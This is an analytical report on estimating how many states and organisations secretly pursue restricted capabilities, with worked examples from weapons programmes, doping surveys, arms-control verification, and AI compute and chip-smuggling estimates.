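Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake, can also estimate d from two lists of secret programmes. The biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see what share is marked.

Suppose one list has 12 cases, another has 10, and six cases are on both. The first list caught six of the ten cases on the second, so its detection rate appears to be 60%. If its 12 cases are 60% of the total, there are 20 in all:

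N = (12 × 10)/6 = 20

The two lists contain 16 different cases between them, so four are on neither.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a case no more likely to be on the other. Intelligence lists don't meet this condition because the people who compile them share information. Baker describes how IAEA inspectors rely on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites. Scholars' datasets don't meet it either, since many draw on the same few government reports. If tips had raised the overlap from six cases to nine, the formula would give a total of 13, which is the number of different cases on the two lists, and the forecaster would conclude that no cases were hidden.

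Even if two agencies never communicated, their lists would overlap too much, because some programmes are easier to find than others. A reactor large enough to make plutonium for ten bombs a year gives off as much heat as a small city, which satellites can detect, according to the National Academies. A centrifuge plant of similar output would look like an ordinary industrial building. Suppose there are ten conspicuous programmes and ten well-hidden ones, and each agency finds 90% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the hidden ones. Each list would have ten programmes, about eight of which would be on both, so the formula would give a total of about 12 instead of 20.

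Shared information and uneven visibility both make the estimate too low. False accusations can make it too high, because an invented case tends to appear on only one list. Horowitz and Narang listed 21 states that sought or had biological weapons, and Poor Toulabi listed 11, with nine states on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 26 states. That estimate is unusable, because Poor Toulabi examined and rejected nine of the 12 states that appear only on the longer list. If an analyst has first removed the false cases, the estimate from two intelligence lists is best treated as a minimum.

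### Doping in athletics

Sport is one of the few areas where known rule-breaking can be compared with an estimate of the total. Anti-doping laboratories test several hundred thousand samples a year, and 1–2% come back positive. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports surveys of athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. In all, 2,167 athletes took part, about 93% of those approached.

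An athlete who admits doping risks a ban, so the survey was designed so that no single answer could show whether an athlete had doped. Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell in the first ten days of a month, the athlete said whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, they said whether they had knowingly broken doping rules in the past twelve months. The tablet recorded a "yes" or "no" and the response time, but only the athlete knew which question they had answered.

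The researchers could still estimate the share of athletes who had doped. About 67% of athletes should have got the doping question and 33% the harmless one, to which half would say yes. If y is the share of all athletes who said yes, the share who doped is (y − 0.165)/0.671. At Daegu, y was about 46%, which gives an estimate of 43.6%. The estimate for Doha was 57.1%.

Some athletes tapped through the screens so fast that they may not have read them, and these athletes were more likely to say yes. When Ulrich and colleagues removed the fastest 30% or more, the estimates fell to 30–31% and 45–49%, which they regard as minimums. They argue that most other errors, such as dopers lying, would have made the estimates too low.

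The main challenge came from *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022). Andrea Petróczi had worked on the original survey, which also tried another method at both events. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. Each birthday statement had a 50% chance of being true, so the average answer should have been two without any doping, and higher with it. The average was below two at both events, so many athletes must have reported too few true statements. Any estimate of doping depends on why they did so.

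Petróczi and colleagues assumed that some athletes had ignored the instructions and picked a low number to look innocent. On that assumption, they estimated doping rates of 21.2% at Daegu and 10.6% at Doha. They noted that most surveys of this kind in elite sport have found rates between 0 and 25%, and warned against assuming that the highest estimate is closest to the truth.

In reply, Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, pointed to a control question about vitamins and other legal supplements. The counting method implied that 8.6% of athletes at Doha had used them, whereas the original survey and other research put the figure at around 70%. Ulrich and colleagues suggested that athletes had lost count because they had to keep the total in their heads. A model that allows for this gives much higher doping rates from the same answers.

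| Measure | Daegu | Doha |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tests at the event | 0.5% (2 of 440) | 3.6% (24 of 670) |
| Original survey, all answers | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| Original survey, without the fastest answers | 30–31% | 45–49% |
| Counting method, Petróczi and colleagues | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Counting method, Ulrich and colleagues | 36.7% | 39.9% |

The supplement question is strong evidence against the lowest estimates, because athletes had little reason to hide supplement use. It does not prove that the 43.6% estimate is right, and the drop in that estimate after hasty answers were removed suggests it is too high. The dispute matters less at Daegu, where even the lowest estimate is more than forty times the rate of positive tests. Dividing the rate of positive tests by the survey estimates gives a d of 1–2% at Daegu and 6–34% at Doha.

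These figures understate how often dopers are eventually caught. A championship test mostly detects recent use, whereas the survey asked about a whole year, during which athletes might have faced other tests. Play the Game's *Study shows at least 30% doping prevalence in 2011 athletic championships* reports that the Athletics Integrity Unit nonetheless accepted that doping is significantly more common than positive tests imply. The survey results took almost six years to publish because the World Anti-Doping Agency and the athletics federation disagreed about who had the authority to release them.

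A forecaster shouldn't apply a d of 2% to weapons programmes. An athlete can dope with one or two helpers, but South Africa's bomb programme employed about 1,000 people over its lifetime, any of whom might have talked. The doping result is more relevant to attempts by individuals and small groups, and to any case where officials cite a low rate of detected violations as proof that few people cheat.

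The survey method will not work for states because there are too few of them. With 1,203 athletes, the Daegu estimate had a margin of error of about four percentage points. With 20 governments, the margin would be about 33 points, even if every official answered honestly. The method could work for populations of a thousand or more, such as stem-cell clinics or biologists with the skills to make a virus.

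## How do cost, secrecy and visibility change the number who try?

A base rate from one technology applies to another only if actors face similar costs, risks and rewards, and often they don't. A state that wants a nuclear bomb must build plants that satellites may notice, but it can get spyware by signing a contract. A forecaster who uses a rate from another technology therefore has to adjust it, most obviously for the cost of an attempt and for how easily an actor can hide one.

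### Five technologies compared

The simplest way for a country to make its own bomb material is to build a small reactor and a crude reprocessing plant. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Iraq spent 10 to 20 times as much because it pursued several enrichment methods at once, in complex and sometimes redundant facilities. OTA says a full-scale programme, especially a secret one, can cost much more than an open one aimed at one or two bombs.

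In other work published in 1993, OTA estimated that a large biological arsenal would cost under about $10 million and a militarily substantial chemical one tens of millions. For spyware and genome editing, the table shows only who could afford an attempt. The figure for Aum Shinrikyo is an upper limit, because the $60 million that Righetti cites covers all the cult's work on weapons of mass destruction. The staffing figures are for programmes described earlier. The traces listed for the three weapons are based on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023). The other traces and the last column are judgements.

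| Technology | Cost of an attempt | People needed | Physical traces | Value if kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Hundreds of millions of dollars at least, by OTA's estimate; billions for Iraq | About 1,000 over the life of South Africa's programme | Large plants, but civilian ones look the same | Low, since a hidden bomb deters nobody |
| Biological weapons | Under about $10 million for a large arsenal, by OTA's estimate; under $60 million for Aum Shinrikyo's failed attempt | About 100 in Iraq; 65,000 in the Soviet Union | Few; microscopic agents and ordinary laboratory equipment | Some, for surprise or deniable attacks |
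| Chemical weapons | Tens of millions of dollars for a substantial arsenal, by OTA's estimate; under $60 million for Aum Shinrikyo's sarin | Unclear; Aum's own members made a crude weapon | Chemical plants that resemble civilian ones | Some, for surprise attacks |
| Spyware | Affordable for at least 74 governments, by Carnegie's count (which includes phone forensics) | A few operators, since the seller employs the engineers | Contracts, and marks on targets' phones | High, since a target who knows can change phones |
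| Heritable genome editing | Affordable for one scientist's team | A small team | Almost none beyond those of a fertility clinic | Some for parents; no fame for the scientist |

Costs vary as much within a technology as between technologies. The Soviet biological programme employed 650 times as many people as Iraq's, so "the cost of a biological weapon" means little unless the forecaster specifies how powerful the weapon is.

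### Cost acts twice

An actor can try only if it can afford to, and it will try only if it expects the attempt to be worth the price. A fall in cost can therefore raise both the number of capable actors, C, and the attempt share, q. An attempt is worthwhile if

pV > c + rL

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of the capability, c is the cost of the attempt, r is the chance that others expose and punish it, and L is what the actor would then lose.

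A state with a 50% chance of being exposed, and of then losing an ally's protection worth $20 billion to it, faces an expected penalty of $10 billion. If the programme's cost falls from $2 billion to $1 billion, the sum of cost and expected penalty falls only from $12 billion to $11 billion, which will rarely change the decision. For an isolated state with nothing to lose, the same fall halves the total. Cheaper technology should therefore raise q most among actors with little to lose from exposure.

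Forecasters can express such a change in odds, meaning the number of actors that try for each one that doesn't. Doubling a share of 60% would give an impossible 120%, whereas doubling its odds gives 75%. If a change multiplies the odds by k, the new share is

q′ = kq/(1 − q + kq)

A share of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. Doubling them gives 2 to 3, or a share of 40%. If cheaper entry also raises the number of capable actors from 20 to 40, the expected number of attempts rises from 5 to 16:

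| | 20 capable actors | 40 capable actors |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt share 25% | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
| Attempt share 40% (odds doubled) | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |

The doubling is an assumption. The total of 16 also depends on the 20 newcomers being as keen as the original 20, which is doubtful because an actor that badly wanted the capability might already have found the money. If only 10% of the newcomers try at the lower cost, the total is 10 instead of 16.

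To estimate the multiplier, a researcher would need a case in which the cost of an attempt changed for some actors but not for otherwise similar ones. Spyware could provide one if an exporting government stopped licensing sales to some customers, forcing them to find more expensive suppliers. A logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, would then estimate the effect on the odds directly. But reliably detecting a difference between 40% of actors trying and 25% trying takes about 150 actors in each group. There have never been that many states able to build a nuclear weapon, so the multiplier will have to be estimated from larger populations, such as clinics or companies, and may not hold for states.

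### Less risk of punishment, less trust between rivals

Attempts to develop a technology that leaves few traces are easy to hide. For the imaginary state with the ally, cutting the chance of exposure from 50% to 10% lowers the expected penalty from $10 billion to $2 billion. That $8 billion reduction is eight times what the state would save if the programme cost half as much. Actors with a lot to lose from exposure should therefore respond more to visibility than to cost.

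Low visibility also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other's restraint. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why states pay for arms races when they could negotiate the same outcome for less. Coe and Vaynman think states often refuse inspections because inspectors looking for cheating may also find military weaknesses, targets for air strikes or officers willing to join a coup. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman object that a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

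In their model, one state may arm while another watches it. In each period the first state can pay k to develop new weapons, with a chance λ of success, and the other state detects the work with probability τ. Leaving out the discount for delay, a deal can stop the first state from cheating secretly if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is the most the other state can offer in return for restraint, and G is how much better off the first state would be with the weapons than if it were caught. The left side is what the first state would lose on average by cheating, and the right side is what it would gain. It would lose the rewards if the other state detected the work or if the work succeeded, since everyone would see the success.

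With invented values of S = 15, G = 60, k = 1 and a 10% chance of success (λ), the watching state needs at least a 26% chance of detecting the work in each period. Doubling λ to 20% raises that minimum to 67%, so faster weapons programmes require much closer monitoring.

Monitoring also has an upper limit. The more inspectors reveal, the more the watching state could gain by attacking or building up its own forces instead of keeping the deal. If detecting cheating takes more monitoring than security allows, no deal is possible. In the model, if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

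How easily inspectors can check a nuclear ban depends on which activity it covers. They can check a ban on producing bomb material by visiting a fairly small number of large plants. To check a ban on turning that material into weapons, they might need access to many military bases, because the work is quick, small-scale and easy to disguise as tests of conventional explosives.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three sets of negotiations. Iraq suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies could not tell from outside whether the programmes had stopped, and their conclusion in 2002 that the programmes continued was almost entirely presumption. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses,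 while France would not accept general arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most superpower agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

Iraq is a weaker example than it looks because, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge, it planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to limit what inspectors learned. The broader pattern, in which agreements mostly covered things that outsiders could see, doesn't depend on Iraq's motives. Factors other than secrecy also affect arms control. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make it possible.

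When a deal fails for this reason, both rivals may start programmes, so one failure can add more than one actor to the count. Such failures also make attempts more likely to cluster, as nuclear programmes did in the 1970s.

### When civilian and military uses look alike

Outsiders may be able to see a facility but not tell what it is for. A senior American official said in 1967 that intelligence could often locate foreign nuclear facilities but usually couldn't determine what went on inside them without inspection. Vaynman and Volpe therefore ask how easily observers can distinguish each technology's military uses from its civilian ones. They also ask how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it, which they call integration. Wide use makes inspection riskier, because inspectors see many things that the agreement doesn't cover.

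They classified 24 weapons technologies since the beginning of the modern era, some of them more than once because they changed over time, for a total of 29 cases. Four groups result:

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 cases, including long-range rockets after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States mostly rely on their own intelligence or on limited inspections |
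| Hard to distinguish | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreement possible with intrusive inspections or a narrow ban | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and biotechnology since 1953. Agreements almost always fail |

Rockets are their best evidence, because the same technology changed category. In 1964 the Soviet Union's space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States demanded inspections to tell them apart, the Soviet Union refused, and a proposed freeze on missiles failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. American negotiators dropped their demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limits on missiles.

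Space weapons became harder to restrict after the 1960s. In 1967 states agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. The agreement did not provide for inspections because American officials expected to recognise an orbiting weapon. From the 1970s, more spacecraft could approach a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and economies and armies came to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed.

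The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward case because states agreed to it even though biotechnology is in the worst group. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because the treaty has no effective verification. That fairly explains why the treaty is weak, but it means that either a failed negotiation or a signed treaty could have confirmed the prediction. Vaynman and Volpe also assigned the categories themselves, weighing several attributes case by case, so others might place a technology differently.

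Their theory predicts whether states can agree on limits, not how many will seek a weapon. Few states started biological weapons programmes, even though nobody could verify that others had not. Most states may not want a given weapon, so the impossibility of verification does not by itself imply that many will try to get it.

### What a hidden capability is worth

Low visibility can also make a capability less attractive, because a weapon that nobody knows about deters no one and brings no prestige. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but fails to tell the Americans in time.

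Some capabilities stop working once an adversary knows about them. In the 1960s the United States could secretly track Soviet missile submarines. After a spy ring revealed this, the Soviet Union took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover some of the ability. A state with such a capability must choose between revealing it to threaten an adversary and keeping it secret for use in a war. *Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2019) argues that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it and if the adversary would struggle to respond.

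In 1983 the United States published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. This exposed a useful interception method, but the method was not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist a major overhaul of their procedures. The United States had more reason to hide CANOPY WING, which East German intelligence sources described as a secret American programme to disrupt Soviet military communications, because the Soviet Union could have repaired the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily.

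States can sometimes advertise what a weapon can do while withholding the technical data, as Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145*. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft worked, but fed it false details of how they worked. Holmes also warns that a weapon kept too secret may perform badly when needed, because the force never practises with it.

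All this concerns states that already have a capability, and the evidence is mostly American conduct in the Cold War, some of it never officially confirmed. A state deciding whether to start can hide the work and announce the result. The political scientist Vipin Narang calls this "hiding". He distinguishes it from "hedging", where a state builds up its technical ability behind a lawful civilian programme, and "sprinting", where it races openly for a bomb. The loss of deterrence and prestige therefore discourages an attempt mainly when the state would have to keep even a finished weapon secret, for example because a treaty bans it. Even then, the loss may not be enough to deter a state. The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme while denying that it existed.

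Low visibility makes spyware more valuable, because secrecy is part of what the buyer pays for. The same is true of other tools for spying, sabotage or surprise attack, but a weapon meant to impress or deter is worth less when few people know about it.

### A model of hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog built a formal model of how new technology might change the number of secret nuclear programmes that escape detection. It gives technologies that help a state build and hide a bomb, such as AI design tools and 3D printing, a combined score P. Technologies that help others find it, such as satellites that detect heat, have a score D. The gap between them is the Relative Advantage Index:

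RAI = P − D

The index starts at −30, in the detectors' favour. P then rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, while D rises in steps. P initially doubles about every 36 months in the "Limited AI" scenario, every 25 months in "Disruptive AI" and every seven months in "Transformative AI". For each speed, detectors receive either two modest upgrades, worth 5 and 4 points, or an early "moonshot" programme of three larger ones, worth 12, 10 and 10 points, giving six scenarios in total.

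The model converts the gap into a chance of detection, which is close to 100% when detectors are well ahead, about 50% when the scores are equal, and never below 10%. It multiplies the chance of escaping detection by the rate of attempts, set at 0.05 a year for the whole world, and adds this up over ten years. In a second version, states notice when detectors have fallen behind, and the rate of attempts rises as the index passes about 40, to a maximum of four times its starting level.

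The table shows the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years, with the chance of at least one in brackets.

| Scenario | Modest upgrades | Moonshot | Modest upgrades, opportunism | Moonshot, opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.17 (16%) | 0.00 (0%) | 0.17 (16%) | 0.00 (0%) |
| Disruptive AI | 0.26 (23%) | 0.13 (12%) | 0.36 (30%) | 0.13 (12%) |
| Transformative AI | 0.40 (33%) | 0.39 (32%) | 1.44 (76%) | 0.90 (59%) |

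Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the risk if the technologies that aid proliferation improve slowly, but not if they improve very fast. In that case they favour controls on the technology itself and efforts to reduce states' desire for a bomb.

The chance of detection falls sharply, from about 90% to about 20%, as the index moves from −5 to +5. The values in the first column are therefore close to the number of years in which P is above D multiplied by 0.045, which is the attempt rate times a 90% chance of escaping. P overtakes D after about 6.3 years in the slow scenario, 4.4 in the middle one and 1.1 in the fast one, which gives 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40. These results depend almost entirely on when P overtakes D, and nobody has measured how either changes over time.

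The growth rates come from real trends, including the spread of 3D printing and the pace of AI development. But a doubling in AI performance every seven months is not evidence that the ability to hide an enrichment plant doubles as fast. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery has argued that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they did with earlier equipment. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is different, because its commercial use means states will already have people who can use it. That is plausible for design work, but AI can't remove the need to produce bomb material.

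Without opportunism, the model's expected number of attempts is 0.5 per decade in every scenario, and technology changes only the chance that an attempt escapes. Opportunism raises the expected number in the fast scenario to about 1.5. In the model, visibility therefore changes how many try only through opportunism, and Allison and Herzog say that the settings for opportunism rest on "plausibility rather than precedent". The starting scores, the ceiling on P and the 10% floor are also assumptions.

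The attempt rate has slightly more support. Allison and Herzog assign a 0.5% yearly chance to each of about ten technically advanced states, or about 0.05 attempts a year in total. As a check, they count the four secret programmes discovered between 1991 and 2024 and exclude Iraq's and North Korea's, which began before 1991. That leaves two, or 0.06 a year. But Jo and Gartzke date Iran's programme to 1984, and excluding it too leaves only Syria's, or 0.03 a year, before any correction for undiscovered programmes. Jo and Gartzke also count twelve starts between 1968 and 1984, or 0.7 a year, which is fourteen times the model's rate. Because the model limits the effect of opportunism to a fourfold increase, it excludes a return to the rate of the 1970s.

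In Allison and Herzog's model, raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would cut the risk in the fast scenario by about 6%, not by half as they write, because the chance of escaping detection would fall only from 90% to 85%. They present the model as an aid to thinking and not a forecast. Its main use for a forecaster is to show which numbers are missing.

### Do cheaper and less visible technologies attract more actors?

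Spyware fits the simple claim best. It is cheap to buy and easy to conceal, and it has far more known pursuers than any of the weapons, although its lawful everyday uses explain part of the difference.

Biological weapons are cheaper than nuclear weapons and much easier to hide, yet the strict count has only 11 pursuers, compared with Bleek's 17 for nuclear weapons. Hidden programmes could explain this gap. If 80% of nuclear programmes and about half of biological ones have been discovered, there were about 21 of each. Even then, many more states could make a crude biological weapon than a nuclear one, so a smaller share of the capable states tried.

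Chemical weapons are harder to hide than biological ones because battlefield use requires tonnes of them, but about twice as many states sought them. One likely reason is that armies knew how to use them, whereas most biological programmes never found a reliable way to spread their agents. Heritable genome editing fits even less well with the idea that more actors pursue capabilities that are easier to develop and hide. It needs just a small team and a clinic, but only one team is known to have used it to start a pregnancy.

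Changes within a single technology are better evidence, because the purpose stays the same. In the nuclear case, technical knowledge and industry spread, but new programmes stopped after 1984, so other influences must have outweighed easier access.

The five technologies show that demand can outweigh cost and visibility, but both may still matter, because the technologies also differ in usefulness, legality and age. A forecaster can raise C with some confidence when costs fall, because more actors can then afford the capability. The multiplier on the odds needs a wide range, including values below one for a capability that is worth less when hidden. With 40 capable actors and a starting share of 25%, multipliers from 0.5 to 3 give 6 to 20 attempts.

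## Who could pursue restricted AI capabilities, and what do attempts so far show?

An actor that wants a restricted AI capability can train a frontier model, match one later at lower cost, adapt an open-weight model, or steal or copy a private one. These routes need very different amounts of money and skill, so the number of capable actors, C, is about a dozen for training a frontier model and many thousands for adapting an open-weight one.

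### Training a frontier model

The number of companies that train models at or near the frontier depends on a judgement about which ones to include. A strict list has seven: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. A looser list might add Microsoft, Amazon, ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and the French company Mistral, for a total of fourteen.

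The world's stock of chips gives a rough check on these numbers. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report from the AI research institute Epoch AI, says that 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3% of the global stock at the end of 2025, and about what xAI had at the time. The whole stock was therefore around 22 million, enough for 33 developers of xAI's size. The true number must be well below 33, because the largest cloud companies own far more than xAI and many chips run existing models instead of training new ones. At the $25,000 to $31,000 per chip that recent sales imply, xAI's stock would cost about $17–21 billion.

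A treaty binds governments, and fewer governments than companies could train a frontier model. Astral Codex Ten claims that no country except the United States and China can do much with AI. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, expects this to change. It says governments have begun to prioritise "sovereign AI", meaning AI under national control, and that more competing, politically aligned AI blocs could emerge. It also thinks a fall in AI investment could shift attention to cheaper open models, which would let smaller countries compete by applying AI instead of building frontier models. In that case C would grow for adapting models but perhaps not for training them.

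Adding the number of governments to the number of companies would count some actors twice. A covert project run by the Chinese government would probably use staff and chips from companies such as Alibaba, so the government and those companies would count as one pursuer. A company that hid a project from its own government would count separately.

### Matching a model later

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. That August, two graduate students at Brown University released a model of the same size, which they said had cost about $50,000 in computing. In April 2022, OpenAI gave a small group of users access to DALL-E 2, an image generator. Stability AI published a comparable one for anyone to download that August. Nobody broke a rule in either case. Both cases are old, and matching today's frontier models costs far more.

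Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, estimated in May 2025 that Chinese models were three to six months behind their American rivals. If that lag applied to a restricted capability, a developer that limited access for a year would have a Chinese competitor after three to six months, and would spend the rest of the year withholding something available elsewhere. But the estimate is for models in general, and a single skill, such as finding flaws in software, could take much more or less time to match.

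The computing capacity needed to reach a given capability also falls as training methods improve. The table assumes that it falls by two-thirds each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, and that chip prices stay the same.

| Years later | H100-equivalents needed for the same capability | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | $2.5–3.1 billion |
| 1 | 33,000 | $0.8–1.0 billion |
| 2 | 11,000 | $280–350 million |
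| 4 | 1,200 | $31–39 million |

In this example, a medium-sized business can afford a project that only the richest companies could afford four years earlier. A treaty that caps training at a fixed amount of computing would weaken at the same rate, because in about four years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 10^26 today. Astral Codex Ten gives improving chips and algorithms as one reason to finish Plan A's work within a few decades. Once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous model, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

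The AI researcher Steven Byrnes expects a more abrupt change. He thinks the path to human-level AI depends on researchers who test new ideas on very small models and publish the results. Once they have found and developed the right approach, he writes, tens of thousands of actors will probably be able to train superintelligence from scratch. This would raise C about a thousandfold, even if nobody hid any chips. Nobody has found such an approach yet, so a forecaster should treat this as a separate scenario instead of averaging his figure with today's dozen.

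For now, skilled people are scarce, as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. If a serious attempt to match a frontier model took 100 such people, there could be at most 50 attempts at once, even if all 5,000 took part. The figure of 100 is an assumption, and AI systems that can do research would lower it.

### Using someone else's model

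Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall the copies. Adapting the model takes far less equipment than training one, and the sixteen chips that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep cost about $500,000. Scher and colleagues estimate that 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If one in ten of them could lead such a project, C would be 7,000. These actors can only reach capabilities that the open model nearly has already, so a restriction on this route has to take effect before publication.

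An actor who stole the weights of a private model would gain the frontier capability without the cost of training. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that keeping weights from foreign adversaries would take a level of security never seen before. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study that reached a similar conclusion about today's top data centres and the most advanced ones under construction. These are assessments of what attackers could do, not counts of attempts. Some thefts may also go unnoticed, because copying the weights leaves the original in place. As a guess, perhaps ten to twenty states have intelligence services good enough to make a serious attempt.

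A developer can copy a model's capabilities through distillation, which means training a new model on the original's outputs. Companies routinely distill their own models, but American developers' terms of service forbid customers from using distillation to build a rival. According to written testimony by Mahmood (2026), OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were using distillation to take American capabilities. Mahmood calls these campaigns attacks and groups them with economic espionage.

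OpenAI competes with the companies it accused, and it sent its memo to lawmakers who could act against them. Even if the accusation is entirely correct, it describes a breach of contract, not an export control violation. It also adds few names to C. A company needs chips and engineers to turn another model's answers into a good model of its own, so most companies able to copy a frontier model are already listed as able to match one.

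### How much computing capacity could stay hidden?

A researcher at MIRI has guessed that a total of 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring in the member countries of an agreement like the one MIRI drafted, though he stresses that nobody knows. He expects the number to fall over time as chips wear out and inspectors find more of them.

The AI Futures Project estimated, with an 80% interval, that a single Chinese effort could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity before Plan A began. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and carries out the diversion competently, and that the United States competently carries out its side of the plan. It covers what China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, though American officials might still have strong suspicions.

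In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million. That is towards the lower end of the interval, which would run from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The 1.5% that Plan A allows for is just above the upper end. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI computing capacity sits in data centres large enough for countries to declare, but the owners may not declare them honestly.

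MIRI's guess is 0.05% to 2.3% of the stock at the end of 2025, so the two estimates are similar as percentages. They diverge as the world makes more chips, because a fixed percentage of a growing stock means more hidden chips each year. The upper end of MIRI's guess is below Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips already smuggled into China. China could declare those chips if it joined the treaty, so they don't count as hidden under it, but they show that traders could plausibly move half a million chips without permission.

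Both estimates measure computing capacity, and neither gives a number of actors. MIRI's total could belong to one project or to hundreds, and the AI Futures Project's interval describes one project by one state. A hidden stock does set a ceiling on the number of projects. If H is the hidden stock and m is the smallest stock that a serious project needs, then

N ≤ H/m

The table applies this to both ends of MIRI's guess. It assumes that an H100 peaks at 10^15 operations a second and that a training run achieves 40% of that.

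| Smallest useful project | What it could train in 100 days | Most projects if 10,000 are hidden | Most projects if 500,000 are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 10 | 500 |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 | 50 |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 5 |

The top row is roughly the scale of DeepSeek-R1 and exceeds the draft's limit of 10^24. Hundreds of actors could therefore break the treaty with the same hidden chips that would support only five much larger attempts. The true ceilings are lower because many hidden chips would be held in small lots by owners who don't know or trust one another.

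A project of this size might also be slow. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (rapid improvement driven by AI doing AI research). In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, so the covert project would finish at about the time the plan no longer needed to stop it. That result depends on how much the project can learn from research published elsewhere, which is deliberately slowed in the scenario.

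### Chip smuggling

The best evidence of how actors respond to an AI restriction comes from the US controls on selling advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022. Epoch AI lists twelve named cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. The list leaves out attempts known to have failed, so it is closer to a count of successes than of attempts.

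Two cases account for about 90% of the total. US prosecutors allege that people working for Supermicro, an American server maker, diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, but in the indictment they explicitly claim only that $510 million worth reached China. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The median case involved about 2,200 H100-equivalents, and the smallest involved a student with six chips. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court, and Megaspeed's missing chips may not have gone to China.

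C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade and procurement records and found much smaller transactions. It identified 50 shipments diverted to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in all. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Together, these transactions are worth less than 1% of the Supermicro case, so the number of transactions and the volume of trade are poor guides to each other.

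To estimate the total, Epoch AI adjusted the alleged volume for false reports and undetected smuggling, using the same logic as the formula N = a × t/d. Its median assumptions are that 80% of the reporting is accurate and about a quarter of smuggling is detected. Applied directly to the alleged volume of 282,000, these would give about 920,000. Epoch AI's median for this method is lower, at 530,000, because it also discounts individual cases and allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

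Epoch AI's second method counts sales by vendors. It assumes that 38 to 150 vendors operated in 2024, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Mid-range values of 75 vendors and 1,600 chips each give 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks vendors handle about 82% of the trade, so it then adds chips to account for the rest. Over both years, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

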